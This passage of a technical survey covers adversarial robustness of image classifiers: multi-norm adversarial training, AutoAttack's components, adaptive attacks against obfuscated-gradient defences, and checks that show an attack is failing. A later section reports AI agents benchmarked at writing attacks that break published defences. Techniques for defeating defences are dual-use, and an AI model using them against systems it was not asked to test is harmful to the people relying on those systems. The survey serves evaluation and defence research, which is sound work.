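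Later work suggests that much of the robustness in a second norm can be added with little extra training. Croce and Hein fine-tuned a network trained only in L∞ for three epochs against several norms. Accuracy on the union rose from 7.7% to between 40.6% and 42.6%, depending on the strategy, while L∞ accuracy fell from 48.1% to between 43% and 45%. MSD led "max" by only 0.4 points here, so its large advantage in the earlier table may be due in large part to how each method was tuned.

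Their own method, E-AT, attacks in only one norm per batch, L1 or L∞, and reached 42.2% in a third of the time that "max" took. It leaves out L2 because a linear classifier that resists two sets of changes also resists every weighted average of changes from the two sets. With L1 and L∞ limits of 12 and 8/255, these averages include every L2 change up to about 0.61, more than the usual limit of 0.5. The two sets alone cover L2 changes only up to 0.22. Deep networks are not linear, but the fine-tuned network still reached 68.1% in L2.

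*RAMP* (Jiang and Singh, 2024) narrowed the trade-off further. For images that the network classifies correctly under one norm's attack, RAMP adds a penalty that pulls the outputs under the other norm's attack towards the correct ones. The penalty resembles logit pairing, but RAMP also trains on the worse of the two perturbations, and Jiang and Singh tested it with AutoAttack. Fine-tuned networks reached a union accuracy of 29.1% on ImageNet and 53.3% on CIFAR-10, where Croce and Hein's best was just over 51%. *S2O* (2026) adds a penalty based on weight statistics to RAMP and reports the best union accuracy so far at two settings of the perturbation limits.

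Papers define the union differently, so comparisons of this kind need care. *Generalist++* (2025) defines it as the average of L∞ and L2 accuracy. By that measure, Croce and Hein's original L∞-trained network would score 54%, although it withstood L∞ attacks on 48% of images and attacks in all three norms on only 7.7%.

The conflict is also harder to remove when some of the attacks are not norm-bounded. *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* (2025) considers 21 attacks, including "semantic" ones that imitate natural corruptions. It measures how three epochs of fine-tuning against one type of attack change accuracy against the others. Losses outweighed gains overall. Training against norm-bounded attacks usually improved robustness to semantic attacks, but training against most semantic attacks reduced robustness to norm-bounded ones.

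### Attacks that nobody listed

However many perturbation types a network is trained on, an attacker can look for another or combine two of them. Tramèr and Boneh tested such combinations on networks trained with the "max" strategy, using part of the perturbation budget for a rotation and shift and the rest for an L∞ change. Accuracy fell from 83.8% under the union of the two attacks to 62.6% under the combination on MNIST, and from 65.7% to 56.0% on CIFAR-10. Combining L∞ and L1 changes lowered CIFAR-10 accuracy less, from 61.1% to 58.0%, as expected if the network is close to linear near each image.

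Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, introduced ImageNet-UA, a benchmark of attacks not used in a network's training, including four new ones. Existing defences had little robustness to these attacks, and L∞ scores were a narrow measure of how a network would perform. Training on several norms helps only partly. Jiang and Singh's networks, trained this way, averaged 75.5% accuracy on common image corruptions but only 26.1% under the union of a set of unseen attacks.

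*Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS* (2026) also found uneven protection outside image classification, in systems that detect intrusions into computer networks. Adversarial training reduced the average success rate of attacks from 56% to 25%, but the benefit depended on the type of attack and on the examples used in training.

A finite list of perturbations can be enough when something outside the model restricts the attacker, such as a sensor that can only err by a known amount. For photographs, and especially text, nobody has a formula for every change that preserves the meaning. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* notes that realistic variation does not fit the form of a small perturbation added to an image. *Learning to Verify* (2026) describes continual robust training as a way to adapt to new attacks without repeatedly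 rebuilding the model. This shortens how long a new attack works, but the defender still has to discover the attack first.

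## Evaluating with attack ensembles and adaptive attacks

One attack seldom gives a reliable score, even when defender and attacker agree on the perturbation set. Suppose three attacks search the same box around each of ten images that the model classifies correctly when unattacked. Attack A fools the model on images 1, 2 and 3, attack B on images 3 and 4, and attack C on image 5. Accuracy is 70% under A, 80% under B and 90% under C. But a real attacker can try all three on every image, and at least one works on five of the ten, so the joint accuracy is 50%. The average of the three scores, 80%, is the expected accuracy against an attacker who picks one of the attacks at random.

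The joint score is the share of images that the model classifies correctly under every attack in the ensemble. Adding an attack can lower this score but never raise it, so a poor attack wastes only computing time. An added attack helps more if it fails for different reasons than the others. Cross-entropy attacks fail where the model is so confident that the gradient vanishes, attacks with small steps fail where the loss is bumpy, and random searches fail where very few directions lead to an error. The joint score is still too high if all the attacks miss the adversarial examples near an image.

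### The four parts of AutoAttack

*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) combines four attacks into AutoAttack. AutoAttack uses the same settings for every model, because a badly chosen step size or loss had made many published evaluations unreliable.

| Attack | Information used | Effort per image |
|---|---|---|
| APGD with cross-entropy | Gradients | One run of 100 steps |
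| APGD with a targeted logit loss | Gradients | Nine runs of 100 steps, each towards a different wrong class |
| FAB | Gradients | Nine runs of 100 steps, each towards a different wrong class |
| Square Attack | Output scores only | One run of 5,000 queries |

APGD, short for Auto-PGD, chooses its own step size and adds momentum, so each move also carries on part of the previous one. For the pixel box, it first computes an ordinary PGD step and then blends it with the last move:

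$$z_{t+1}=\Pi_S\big(\delta_t+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_xL)\big),$$

$$\delta_{t+1}=\Pi_S\big(\delta_t+0.75\,(z_{t+1}-\delta_t)+0.25\,(\delta_t-\delta_{t-1})\big).$$

APGD starts with a step size α of 2ε, the full width of the box. In a run of 100 steps, it checks α after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. It halves α if fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or if the last check left α unchanged and the best loss has not improved since. After each halving, the search resumes from the best point so far. The large early steps can cross the kind of dip in the loss that trapped PGD on the logit-pairing networks, and the small later steps climb the peak the search has reached.

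Croce and Hein compared APGD with six versions of PGD (three step sizes, each with and without momentum) on 43 networks trained for L∞ robustness. With cross-entropy as the loss, APGD reduced accuracy further than the best of the six on 32 networks. The exceptions were mostly networks with masked gradients, where PGD did best with a constant step of 2ε. Average accuracy was only slightly lower under APGD (54.0%) than under the most reliable version of PGD (54.8%). Changing the loss had a larger effect, as average accuracy fell to 50.4% when PGD maximised the difference between two logits instead of cross-entropy.

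### A loss that ignores the scale of the logits

AutoAttack's second loss is the difference of logits ratio, or DLR. Let z_y be the logit of the correct class, and let z_(1), z_(2), z_(3) be the logits in decreasing order. Then

$$\mathrm{DLR}=-\,\frac{z_y-\max_{i\ne y}z_i}{z_{(1)}-z_{(3)}}.$$

The loss lies between −1 and 0 when the model classifies the input correctly, and becomes positive when another class has a higher logit than the correct one. Adding a constant to every logit changes neither the numerator nor the denominator, and multiplying every logit by a positive constant scales both equally. A defender therefore can't change the loss by shifting or rescaling the logits, which would leave the model's predictions the same.

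For the logits (5, 3, 1, 0), with the first class correct, the DLR loss is −(5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = −0.5 and the cross-entropy is 0.15. If the defender multiplies the logits by ten, the DLR loss is still −0.5, but the cross-entropy and its gradient almost vanish. This happened by accident in a CIFAR-10 network by Atzmon and colleagues, where nearly every component of the cross-entropy gradient was exactly zero. Dividing the logits by a constant made PGD much more effective.

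To aim at a particular wrong class t, AutoAttack uses

$$-\,\frac{z_y-z_t}{z_{(1)}-\tfrac12\big(z_{(3)}+z_{(4)}\big)}.$$

The denominator has to change because the original would make the loss stay at −1 whenever the target ranked third. In 35 of 36 cases on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, nine targeted runs lowered accuracy more than five untargeted restarts did, in one case by 12.5 points more.

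### The boundary attack and the query attack

FAB searches for the nearest adversarial example instead of the highest loss inside the box. It treats the boundary between the correct class and a target class as flat, moves towards it, and repeats the calculation from the new point. The attack succeeds if the adversarial example it finds is within ε of the original input. FAB uses gradients of the logits, which do not vanish when the model is overconfident.

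Square Attack changes random square patches of the image and keeps a change if it brings the model closer to an error. It needs no gradients, so it can work when misleading gradients cause every other attack in the ensemble to fail.

### What the re-evaluation found

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 models from 35 papers. The table lists six CIFAR-10 networks at ε = 8 or very close to it. They are Mądry and colleagues' network, TRADES, defences by Atzmon and colleagues, by Wang and Zhang, and by Pang and colleagues, and k-winners-take-all, a network that keeps only the largest activations in each layer.

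| Network | Published | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, targeted DLR | FAB | Square | Joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues | 47.0% | 44.8% | 44.3% | 44.8% | 53.1% | 44.0% |
| TRADES | 56.4% | 55.3% | 53.1% | 53.5% | 59.4% | 53.1% |
| Atzmon and colleagues | 43.2% | 79.7% | 41.2% | 40.7% | 48.0% | 40.2% |
| Wang and Zhang | 66.9% | 69.6% | 29.7% | 29.1% | 66.8% | 26.9% |
| k-winners-take-all | 52.4% | 40.0% | 32.3% | 79.3% | 20.4% | 18.5% |
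| Pang and colleagues | 31.4% | 89.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 35.8% | 0.0% |

Among the 49 models without randomness, AutoAttack gave a lower accuracy than the original paper reported for all but one. The difference exceeded 10 points for 13 models and 30 points for 8. For the exception, whose original evaluation had used 180 restarts of 200 steps, AutoAttack's figure was 0.03 points higher. AutoAttack also changed the models' ranking. Wang and Zhang's network was 20 points more robust than Mądry and colleagues' by its published score, but 17 points less robust under AutoAttack.

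Every attack in the ensemble did badly on at least one network. At worst, cross-entropy APGD left accuracy 89 points higher than the best single attack did, Square Attack 70 points, FAB 59, and targeted DLR only 12. Square Attack did poorly on most CIFAR-10 networks, but its accuracy was the lowest or tied for lowest on all nine MNIST networks.

AutoAttack can be checked on one MNIST network whose designers had proved that at least 93.32% of test images were safe from attack. The network still classified 93.96% correctly under AutoAttack, so the ensemble failed to break at most 0.64% of test images that were vulnerable. This is reassuring, though a network trained to be easy to verify is also likely to be easy to attack.

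Randomised defences need a different evaluation procedure. A single gradient reflects only one random draw, so Croce and Hein averaged 20 gradients for every APGD step. They also scored each image by the attack that did best on average over five runs, because counting any single failure would count lucky draws as successful attacks. All nine randomised models were less robust than published, seven of them by more than ten points.

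### RobustBench and recent scores

RobustBench is a public leaderboard that developed from these tests and ranks more than 120 models. It runs AutoAttack on every entry but is meant to list the best available estimate of each model's robust accuracy, so a successful adaptive attack can lower an entry's score.

Accuracy under attack has risen since 2020, when the best CIFAR-10 network in Croce and Hein's evaluation reached 59.5% at ε = 8. In 2026, Al-Najjar and Jelasity tested several strong published networks in *Breaking the Trade-off between Performance and Cost with an Improved Untargeted APGD*. The most robust one on CIFAR-10 was 93.3% accurate without an attack and 70.7% accurate under targeted APGD. On CIFAR-100, the highest accuracy under attack was about 44%. With an L2 limit of about 0.5, the best CIFAR-10 network was 84.9% accurate under attack.

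The choice of loss matters even on these networks. For one wide residual network design, cross-entropy APGD overstated accuracy relative to targeted APGD by 3.0 points on CIFAR-10, 5.3 on CIFAR-100 and 6.2 on Tiny-ImageNet. The gap grows with the number of classes, which is consistent with the earlier argument about cross-entropy.

Al-Najjar and Jelasity also found a faster search. It first pushes each image away from the class ranked tenth, then maximises the untargeted DLR loss. On the most robust CIFAR-10 network, it matched targeted APGD to within 0.01 points in about a seventh of the time. The search could also save time in adversarial training, but they tested it only for evaluation.

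### Attacks built for one defence

An ensemble with fixed settings cannot account for every component a defender might add. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner attacked nine defences from one 2018 conference. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and the attacks broke six of these completely and one partly, within the perturbation limits each defence had claimed to withstand. Athalye and colleagues identified three causes of obfuscated gradients and found a way round each.

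The first cause is a component with no useful derivative, such as a filter that cleans the image before classification. Suppose the defender rounds every pixel to the nearest tenth before applying the linear classifier with weights (2, −1), and the input is (0.5, 0.2). A tiny change to a pixel almost never changes the rounded value, so the gradient is zero and PGD leaves the input unchanged. Athalye and colleagues solve this with backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The attacker runs the whole defence to get its output, but computes the gradient as if rounding left the image unchanged. The gradient of the margin is then (2, −1) again, and the attack reaches (0.2, 0.5). Rounding does not alter this point, and the classifier gets it wrong.

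The approximation should be used only when computing the gradient. When Athalye and colleagues also removed the approximated component from the forward computation, the attack became many times less effective against one defence and useless against another, because it was then targeting a different model.

Randomness is the second cause. If the defence applies a random transformation t to the image, the attacker maximises the average loss over many draws of t, using the fact that the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients:

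$$\nabla_x\,\mathbb{E}_t\big[L(t(x))\big]=\mathbb{E}_t\big[\nabla_xL(t(x))\big].$$

This is known as expectation over transformation, or EOT.

The third cause is a long computation through which gradients vanish, as in PixelDefend, or grow without limit. If the computation moves the image towards typical training images, the attacker can limit the search to images that it would leave unchanged, and so doesn't need to differentiate through it.

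Five of the seven defences ended with 5% accuracy or less. PixelDefend kept 9%, and a defence for MNIST that used a generative model kept 55%. The other two defences did not obfuscate gradients, and both were forms of adversarial training. Mądry and colleagues' PGD training kept 47% on CIFAR-10 at ε of about 8, in line with their own claims. Na and colleagues' cascade training kept 15% at about half that ε. Because the same attackers used the same methods on every defence, this comparison is some of the best evidence that multi-step adversarial training produces real robustness.

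Later defenders began to include adaptive attacks in their own papers, but often ran them badly. In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen more defences from leading conferences, even though the defenders had attempted adaptive evaluations. No single strategy would have worked on all thirteen. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, because the attack must be adjusted to each defence.

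### A defence that withstood AutoAttack

Fort and Lakshminarayanan's "ensemble everything everywhere", from 2024, appeared to be robust without any adversarial training. It makes copies of the image at several resolutions, adds random noise to them, and attaches a separate classifier to each of several layers of the network. A rule called CrossMax combines the classifiers' scores in three steps:

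1. Subtract each layer's highest score from all of that layer's scores.
2. For each class, subtract the highest score that any layer now gives it.
3. Use each class's third-highest remaining score as its final score.

An error in one layer cannot determine the predicted class on its own. But each class's final score depends on very few of the layers' scores, and a small change to the image can change which ones, so the gradient is unreliable for finding adversarial examples.

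*Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* gives accuracy on 100 test images at ε = 8. From the fourth row on, each attack extends the one above it.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Computed on a copy that averages the layers instead of using CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
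| Gradients averaged over the random noise | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| More steps, more averaging and a loss based on logits | 11.3% | 13.8% |

None of these techniques was new. Apart from the final combination of changes, the largest gain on CIFAR-10 came from replacing CrossMax with a plain average when computing the perturbation. AutoAttack cannot make that change because it applies the same procedure to every model.

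The defence had also seemed convincing because, when Fort and Lakshminarayanan started from a blank image and pushed it without limit towards the class "cat", cat-like features appeared, as often happens with robust models. The defence's failure confirms that a model can have interpretable gradients and very little robustness.

An earlier version of the same evaluation overstated the damage because of a bug, found by Fort, that made perturbations up to ten times larger than the limit. Each stage of the attack applied the limit relative to the previous stage's output instead of the original image. For the corrected PGD attack, the evaluators saved the perturbed images to disk and tested them with a separate program.

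### Why a fixed ensemble can mislead

A team that knows which attack will be used to evaluate its defence may fit the defence to that attack without meaning to. Suppose a team tries ten versions of a defence, all with a true robust accuracy of 40%, and AutoAttack overstates each by a random amount between 0 and 5 points. The scores will average about 42.5%, but the best of the ten will usually be about 44.5%. If the team publishes that version, it has selected the one on which AutoAttack works worst. Training against a weak attack can have the same result, because gradient descent can select parameters on which that attack works poorly.

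*RobustBench*, the paper that introduced the leaderboard, invites outsiders to submit adaptive attacks, especially on entries where AutoAttack gives a warning. One warning appears when Square Attack beats all the gradient attacks, as it did on k-winners-take-all.

Some defences defeat APGD without any such selection. In *Indicators of Attack Failure*, Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021) re-attacked seven defences that others had already broken, using 100 images for each. They ran APGD with its standard settings, then an attack they had repaired for the particular defence.

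| Defence | Original evaluation | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, DLR | Repaired attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | 95% | 99% | 0% | 1% |
| k-winners-take-all | 67% | 35% | 28% | 9% |
| Random input transformations | 32% | 12% | 12% | 0% |
| Ensemble trained for diversity | 48% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Detector of adversarial examples | 77% | 3% | 68% | 1% |
| JPEG compression | 74% | 51% | 70% | 1% |
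| Network that rejects unusual inputs | 75% | 2% | 20% | 3% |

Taking the better APGD result for each defence would have exposed four of the seven. The other three use randomness, have noisy gradients or include a component with no derivative, and their accuracy under APGD was still between 12% and 51%. Pintor and colleagues reduced the accuracy of k-winners-take-all to 9%, half of what remained after the full AutoAttack in Croce and Hein's test, although the two evaluations did not use the same images.

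The network that rejects unusual inputs gives nearly equal scores to all classes when an input is far from its training data. The denominator of the DLR loss is then close to zero, and the search stalls.

AutoAttack is also not always the strongest attack on adversarially trained networks. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026), a review of evaluation methods, cites an attack by Guo and colleagues that beat AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defences. Their attack targets models in which one term of the loss has a much larger gradient than another and misdirects the search.

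### Tests for a failing attack

An evaluator can often detect a faulty attack without knowing how to build a better one. Most tests compare two attacks, one of which must do at least as well as the other if it works properly. Athalye and colleagues listed the first five signs of a faulty attack in this table.

| Warning sign | Why a sound attack would not show it |
|---|---|
| One step fools the model more often than many steps | An iterative search can always do what a single step does |
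| Attacks without gradients beat attacks with them | An attacker with the weights can also run the gradient-free attack |
| Accuracy stays above zero when ε has no limit | The attacker could replace the image with one from another class |
| Random points in the box include errors that the gradient attack missed | A directed search should beat guessing |
| Accuracy does not fall as ε grows | The larger box contains the smaller one |
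| Accuracy keeps falling with more steps or restarts | A finished search has nothing left to gain |

Any of these signs means that the attack is missing adversarial examples, but an attack that shows none of them can still miss some. In the two-pixel example with a hidden unit, FGSM and PGD at ε = 0.3 both stop at the same harmless corner and miss the corner where the model fails. Yet one step does no better than many, and because the same path leads to an error once ε exceeds one third, the attack also passes the tests with a larger ε and with no limit on ε.

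Random sampling would expose the fault here, because about 4% of the points in the box are adversarial and a hundred guesses would almost certainly hit one. For real images, adversarial points can be too rare to find by guessing, so a gradient-free search or more restarts would be better checks.

Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, warned that researchers had begun to treat the five signs as a conclusive test. They focused on defences that inject random noise into the network, which can pass the checklist even when their apparent robustness comes from obfuscated gradients.

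Pintor and colleagues instead looked for faults in the attack's own run. They defined six indicators that a program can compute, each with a remedy:

| Indicator | Remedy |
|---|---|
| The gradient is zero, or computing it causes an error | Use BPDA |
| The loss changes by 10% or more, on average, at random points extremely close to the image | Average the gradient over random noise |
| The search passed through an adversarial example but returned a later, harmless point | Return the best point found |
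| The best loss was still improving over the last ten steps, by at least 1% of its total range | Take more steps or larger ones |
| The perturbation fools the simplified model used to compute it, but not the full defence | Include the whole defence in the attack |
| The attack fails even with no limit on ε | Change the loss |

The third fault was in the PGD code of four widely used software libraries, so many evaluations may have discarded adversarial examples already found. At least one indicator flagged the original evaluation of each of the seven defences, and none flagged PGD on an adversarially trained network that kept 48% accuracy. Pintor and colleagues chose defences whose evaluations they knew to be wrong, so the experiment does not measure how often the indicators would miss a bad evaluation. The last two remedies also need a person to work out what to change.

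A more direct approach is to try the attack on a problem with a known answer. In a test by Zimmermann and colleagues, the evaluator keeps the defended network but retrains its last layer so that every image has an adversarial example nearby. A sound attack should find one for every image. The attack used in the original evaluation of "ensemble everything everywhere" found them for only 60%, so the test would have shown that the attack was too weak before anyone had built a stronger one.

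Smooth progress by the attack is not evidence of robustness. In *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, Durgule (2026) recorded complete PGD runs on small networks trained to classify pictures of clothing. Adversarially trained networks with quite different robust accuracies had much the same loss curves and alignment between successive gradients. The number of steps before the first error distinguished these networks better.

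Gradient masking still occurs in new defences. In *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization*, Zou, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained image classifiers by rewarding correct guesses instead of minimising cross-entropy. On CIFAR-10, a six-layer network's accuracy under PGD rose from 5% to 56%. Perturbations computed on ordinarily trained networks still fooled the reward-trained ones, and Zou and colleagues concluded that the adversarial examples still existed and were only harder to find.

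They also found that combining the method with adversarial training gave more robustness than adversarial training alone against gradient, transfer and query attacks. Under cross-entropy APGD, the combination scored 36.3% and adversarial training alone scored 24.9%. This lead is hard to interpret because the method is known to disrupt the gradients APGD relies on. An attack that averages gradients over noise would be a fairer test.

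### AI agents that write attacks

If breaking a defence now takes careful use of known techniques more often than new ideas, AI agents should be able to do some of the work. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) gave agents the code of 75 image defences, including 51 from real research projects and 24 teaching versions that their programmers had rewritten to be easy to analyse. A defence counted as broken if the agent's attack reduced accuracy to less than half the accuracy on clean images.

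The agents worked in four steps: run the defence, make it differentiable, attack it with FGSM, and extend the attack to PGD. On the real projects, Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed the first step for 31 defences, the second for 22, the third for 13 and the last for 11. Most failures therefore came from problems with the code, before any attack began. No model broke any of the 16 defences written in an old version of the TensorFlow library, because the agents kept calling functions that did not exist in that version.

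Once the agents had working gradients, those gradients were often obfuscated, which is the problem adaptive attacks are meant to overcome, and the agents never found the right correction. Some of the defences had published breaks, but giving an agent the paper that described the break did not significantly improve its results, so contamination probably did not inflate the scores much.

The July 2025 conference version of *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues) has higher scores. It adds results for Claude Opus 4 and the number of defences an ensemble of agents could break.

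| Attacker | Teaching versions broken | Real projects broken |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% | 13% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 54% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Ensemble of agents | 87% | 37% |

Results on the teaching versions did not reliably predict results on real code. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Opus 4 scored almost the same on the teaching versions, but Opus 4 broke more than twice as many real projects. A success on the benchmark also does not always prove that a defence fails, because some of the implementations were simplified or had poor settings.

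These figures probably understate what agents can do now, since the models behind them are well over a year old. More recent evidence comes from attacks on language models. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) noted that human experts routinely did better than automated methods. In *Claudini* (2026), AI agents devised new attack algorithms that outperformed more than thirty published ones, but the paper did not compare them with human experts.

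## Stronger and provable inner steps in training

Better attacks measure a finished model's robustness more accurately, but its weights still depend on the search for adversarial examples during training. Developers can run more search steps, shape the loss so that it is easier to search, or replace the search with a provable bound on the worst loss. Only a provable bound can guarantee robustness, but training with one has so far reduced accuracy substantially.

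### What more attack steps buy

Training with K attack steps takes K + 1 forward and K + 1 backward passes per batch, including the pair for the weight update, compared with one of each in ordinary training.

Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2020), in *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*, varied K while training a wide residual network on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8. They measured robust accuracy with AutoAttack's two APGD attacks and a long attack aimed at each wrong class. The last column shows results for models also trained on 500,000 photographs from a larger collection, labelled by an ordinary classifier.

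| Steps in training | Passes, relative to ordinary training | Accuracy without attack | Robust accuracy | Robust accuracy with extra data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 70.31% | 33.48% | 41.79% |
| 2 | 3 | 87.84% | 47.75% | 53.93% |
| 4 | 5 | 87.98% | 47.91% | 55.49% |
| 8 | 9 | 86.32% | 50.05% | 57.93% |
| 10 | 11 | 84.85% | 50.80% | 58.41% |
| 16 | 17 | 85.90% | 51.31% | 58.87% |

Without extra data, increasing the number of steps from 8 to 10 added 0.75 points, and increasing it from 10 to 16 added 0.51. For 4 to 8 steps, the paper's text gives a gain of 2.59 points, but its table gives 2.14.

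A finer search does not fully explain even these modest gains, because Gowal and colleagues also changed the step size. The steps add up to 10 for K = 1, 2 and 4, about 14 for K = 8 and about 29 for K = 16. The box is 16 wide, so the longer attacks could also reach more of it. The last gain is close to the variation between runs, which had a standard deviation of 0.23 points across ten runs with K = 10.

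Six extra steps require 55% more computation. Training with ten steps in a box enlarged by a fifth, to ε = 9.6, added 1.0 point at ε = 8 without extra computation, twice the gain from the six extra steps.

### How much failure the search explains

The ten-step network classified 84.85% of clean images correctly and 50.80% under the full set of attacks, a drop of 34 points. A plain 40-step PGD attack on the margin was enough to lower its accuracy by 31 points. Most of the remaining failures therefore come from perturbations that an ordinary search finds easily. The model has learned to resist such perturbations on its training images but not on new ones.

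More PGD steps, however, cannot correct a fault that every PGD run shares. When Gowal and colleagues had the training attack maximise the margin instead of cross-entropy, accuracy under 40-step PGD rose to 54.72%, but accuracy under the full set of attacks fell to 48.79%. A large network trained with MART, which gives extra weight to misclassified examples, scored 71.08% under 20-step PGD and 60.63% under the stronger attacks. Inexact search can therefore still lower robust accuracy by several points in multi-step training, but the cause is gradient masking, which more steps may not fix.

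Other changes to the ten-step baseline helped more than extra steps:

| Change | Gain in robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| 16 attack steps instead of 10 | 0.5 points |
| TRADES instead of plain adversarial training | 1.1 points |
| Averaging the weights during training | 1.5 points |
| The largest network in the size comparison | 2.4 points |
| 500,000 extra images | 7.6 points |

Extra data had by far the largest effect, which fits the view that the main problem is generalisation to new images. But going from 500,000 to a million extra images slightly reduced robust accuracy, probably because the added images were less relevant. Gowal and colleagues combined TRADES, weight averaging, a smoother activation function and a network with 267 million parameters, and reached 57.20% accuracy under AutoAttack without extra data and 65.88% with it.

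### Robust overfitting

During robust overfitting, robust accuracy falls on new images but keeps rising on the training images. In ordinary training, accuracy on new images usually levels off instead. Rice, Wong and Kolter drew attention to the problem in 2020, and found that stopping PGD training early gave much of the improvement reported for newer methods.

Gowal and colleagues saw the effect even though they always kept the best checkpoint. Without extra data, increasing training from 200 to 400 epochs reduced robust accuracy from 50.80% to 50.16%. With extra data, 400 epochs were better than 200, but 800 lowered robust accuracy from 58.41% to 56.98%.

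Liu, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *On the Impact of Hard Adversarial Instances on Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, traced robust overfitting to particular training images. They ranked the CIFAR-10 training images by their average loss under attack over the course of training, then trained separate networks on the easiest, a random selection and the hardest, using 10,000 images each. PGD training showed no robust overfitting on the easiest images, overfitted on the random ones and failed altogether on the hardest. Some of the hardest images were ambiguous or mislabelled.

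During training on the full set, the loss on easy images fell first. Later, the loss on the hardest images fell quickly while the error on attacked test images rose. Hard images were still useful if training stopped early.

If this account is right, an exact search would not prevent robust overfitting, because it would make every training image at least as hard as before. But Robey and colleagues' margin-based training used a more thorough search and showed almost no robust overfitting, which is difficult to reconcile with this account.

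### What larger training runs changed

Accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8 rose from 44% for Mądry and colleagues' network to 71% for the best model of 2023. In *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023) fitted scaling laws to such results and found that extra computation improves adversarial training less than it improves ordinary training. Some of the best methods were also hard to reproduce exactly.

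*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) reached 73.71% accuracy under AutoAttack and 93.68% on clean images by training on 500 million samples, most of them synthetic. It attributes the progress to better data, larger scale and a better balance between model size and data. The previous best network was too large for its training budget, and a network with less than a third as many parameters beat it by about a point, at 71.59%. Training on synthetic images alone gave 71.7%.

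These results do not isolate the effect of the number of attack steps at the largest scale. Better inner searches may matter more there, because a network with few generalisation errors left has mostly search errors to fix. However, the network with 73.71% robust accuracy still loses 20 points of accuracy under attack.

### Making the loss easier to search

A trainer can also make a short search more accurate by keeping the loss nearly linear across the box. For an image x with input gradient g, the largest departure from linearity is

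$$\gamma=\max_{\delta\in S}\big|L(x+\delta)-L(x)-\delta\cdot g\big|.$$

Over the pixel box, the linear part adds at most ε‖g‖₁, so

$$\max_{\delta\in S}L(x+\delta)\;\le\;L(x)+\varepsilon\|g\|_1+\gamma.$$

Local linearity regularisation, which Qin and colleagues introduced in 2019, keeps the last two terms small. It trains on

$$L(x)+\lambda\gamma+\mu\,|\delta_\gamma\cdot g|,$$

where δ_γ is the perturbation with the largest departure, and λ and μ set the strength of the penalties.

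The earlier cubic example shows why this can help. Its margin was 1 + 0.5δ − 2δ³, and FGSM stepped to δ = −1 while the error was at δ = +1. The margin departs from its tangent by 2|δ|³, which grows in both directions. A search for the largest departure therefore climbs to an edge from any start except the exact centre, and both edges give the full value of 2. The penalty therefore measures the curvature that FGSM missed. In a real network, however, an inexact search only estimates γ, and the inequality gives no guarantee when γ is replaced by an estimate.

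Johnson and Rim (2026), in *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions*, group this method with others that add a penalty so they can use fewer attack steps. Their own penalty uses no input gradients. It reduces the network's response along directions computed from its weights and the pattern of active ReLUs, and takes as much computation as 2.8 PGD steps. On MNIST it matched 40-step training for perturbations with an L2 norm up to 1.2% of the image's. It fell behind for larger perturbations, which change the pattern of active ReLUs too much for the directions to remain accurate.

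### A bound on the loss at one perturbation

You and Lee (2025), in *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness*, left the attack alone and changed the loss that the weight update minimises. Let f be the logits for the clean image, f′ the logits for the attacked image, and ∇L the gradient of cross-entropy with respect to the logits at f. Then

$$L(f')\;\le\;L(f)+(f'-f)\cdot\nabla L(f)+\tfrac14\|f'-f\|^2.$$

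The first two terms on the right are the tangent to the loss at f. The curvature of cross-entropy in the logits is at most ½ in any direction, so the loss can rise above its tangent by at most a quarter of the squared distance from f. Suppose an attack changes the logits from (2, 0) to (1, 1), with the first class correct. The loss at the attacked image is 0.69, which is below the bound of 0.13 + 0.24 + 0.50 = 0.87.

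With ten-step PGD on a ResNet-18, training on the bound raised CIFAR-10 accuracy under AutoAttack from 48.33% to 49.91% and lengthened training from 2.34 to 2.64 hours. With N-FGSM, accuracy rose from 45.17% to 47.00%. With ordinary random-start FGSM, it fell from 43.34% to 38.48%, which You and Lee attribute to the poor quality of that attack's perturbations.

That failure arises because the inequality bounds the loss at the perturbation the attack found, not the highest loss in S. If an attack returns a harmless perturbation that leaves the logits at (2, 0), the bound is only 0.13, however high the loss is elsewhere in the box. The squared term is also the penalty used in logit pairing, which had rewarded networks for making the attacks they were trained against ineffective.

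### Bounding the whole box

Certified training minimises an upper bound on the loss over every permitted perturbation. The cheapest way to compute one is interval bound propagation, or IBP, which tracks a lower and an upper limit for every value in the network. If the inputs to a linear layer have centres c and half-widths r, the outputs have

$$c'=Wc+b,\qquad r'=|W|\,r,$$

where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. A ReLU then replaces any negative limit with zero. Tracking both c and r takes about as much work as two ordinary forward passes.

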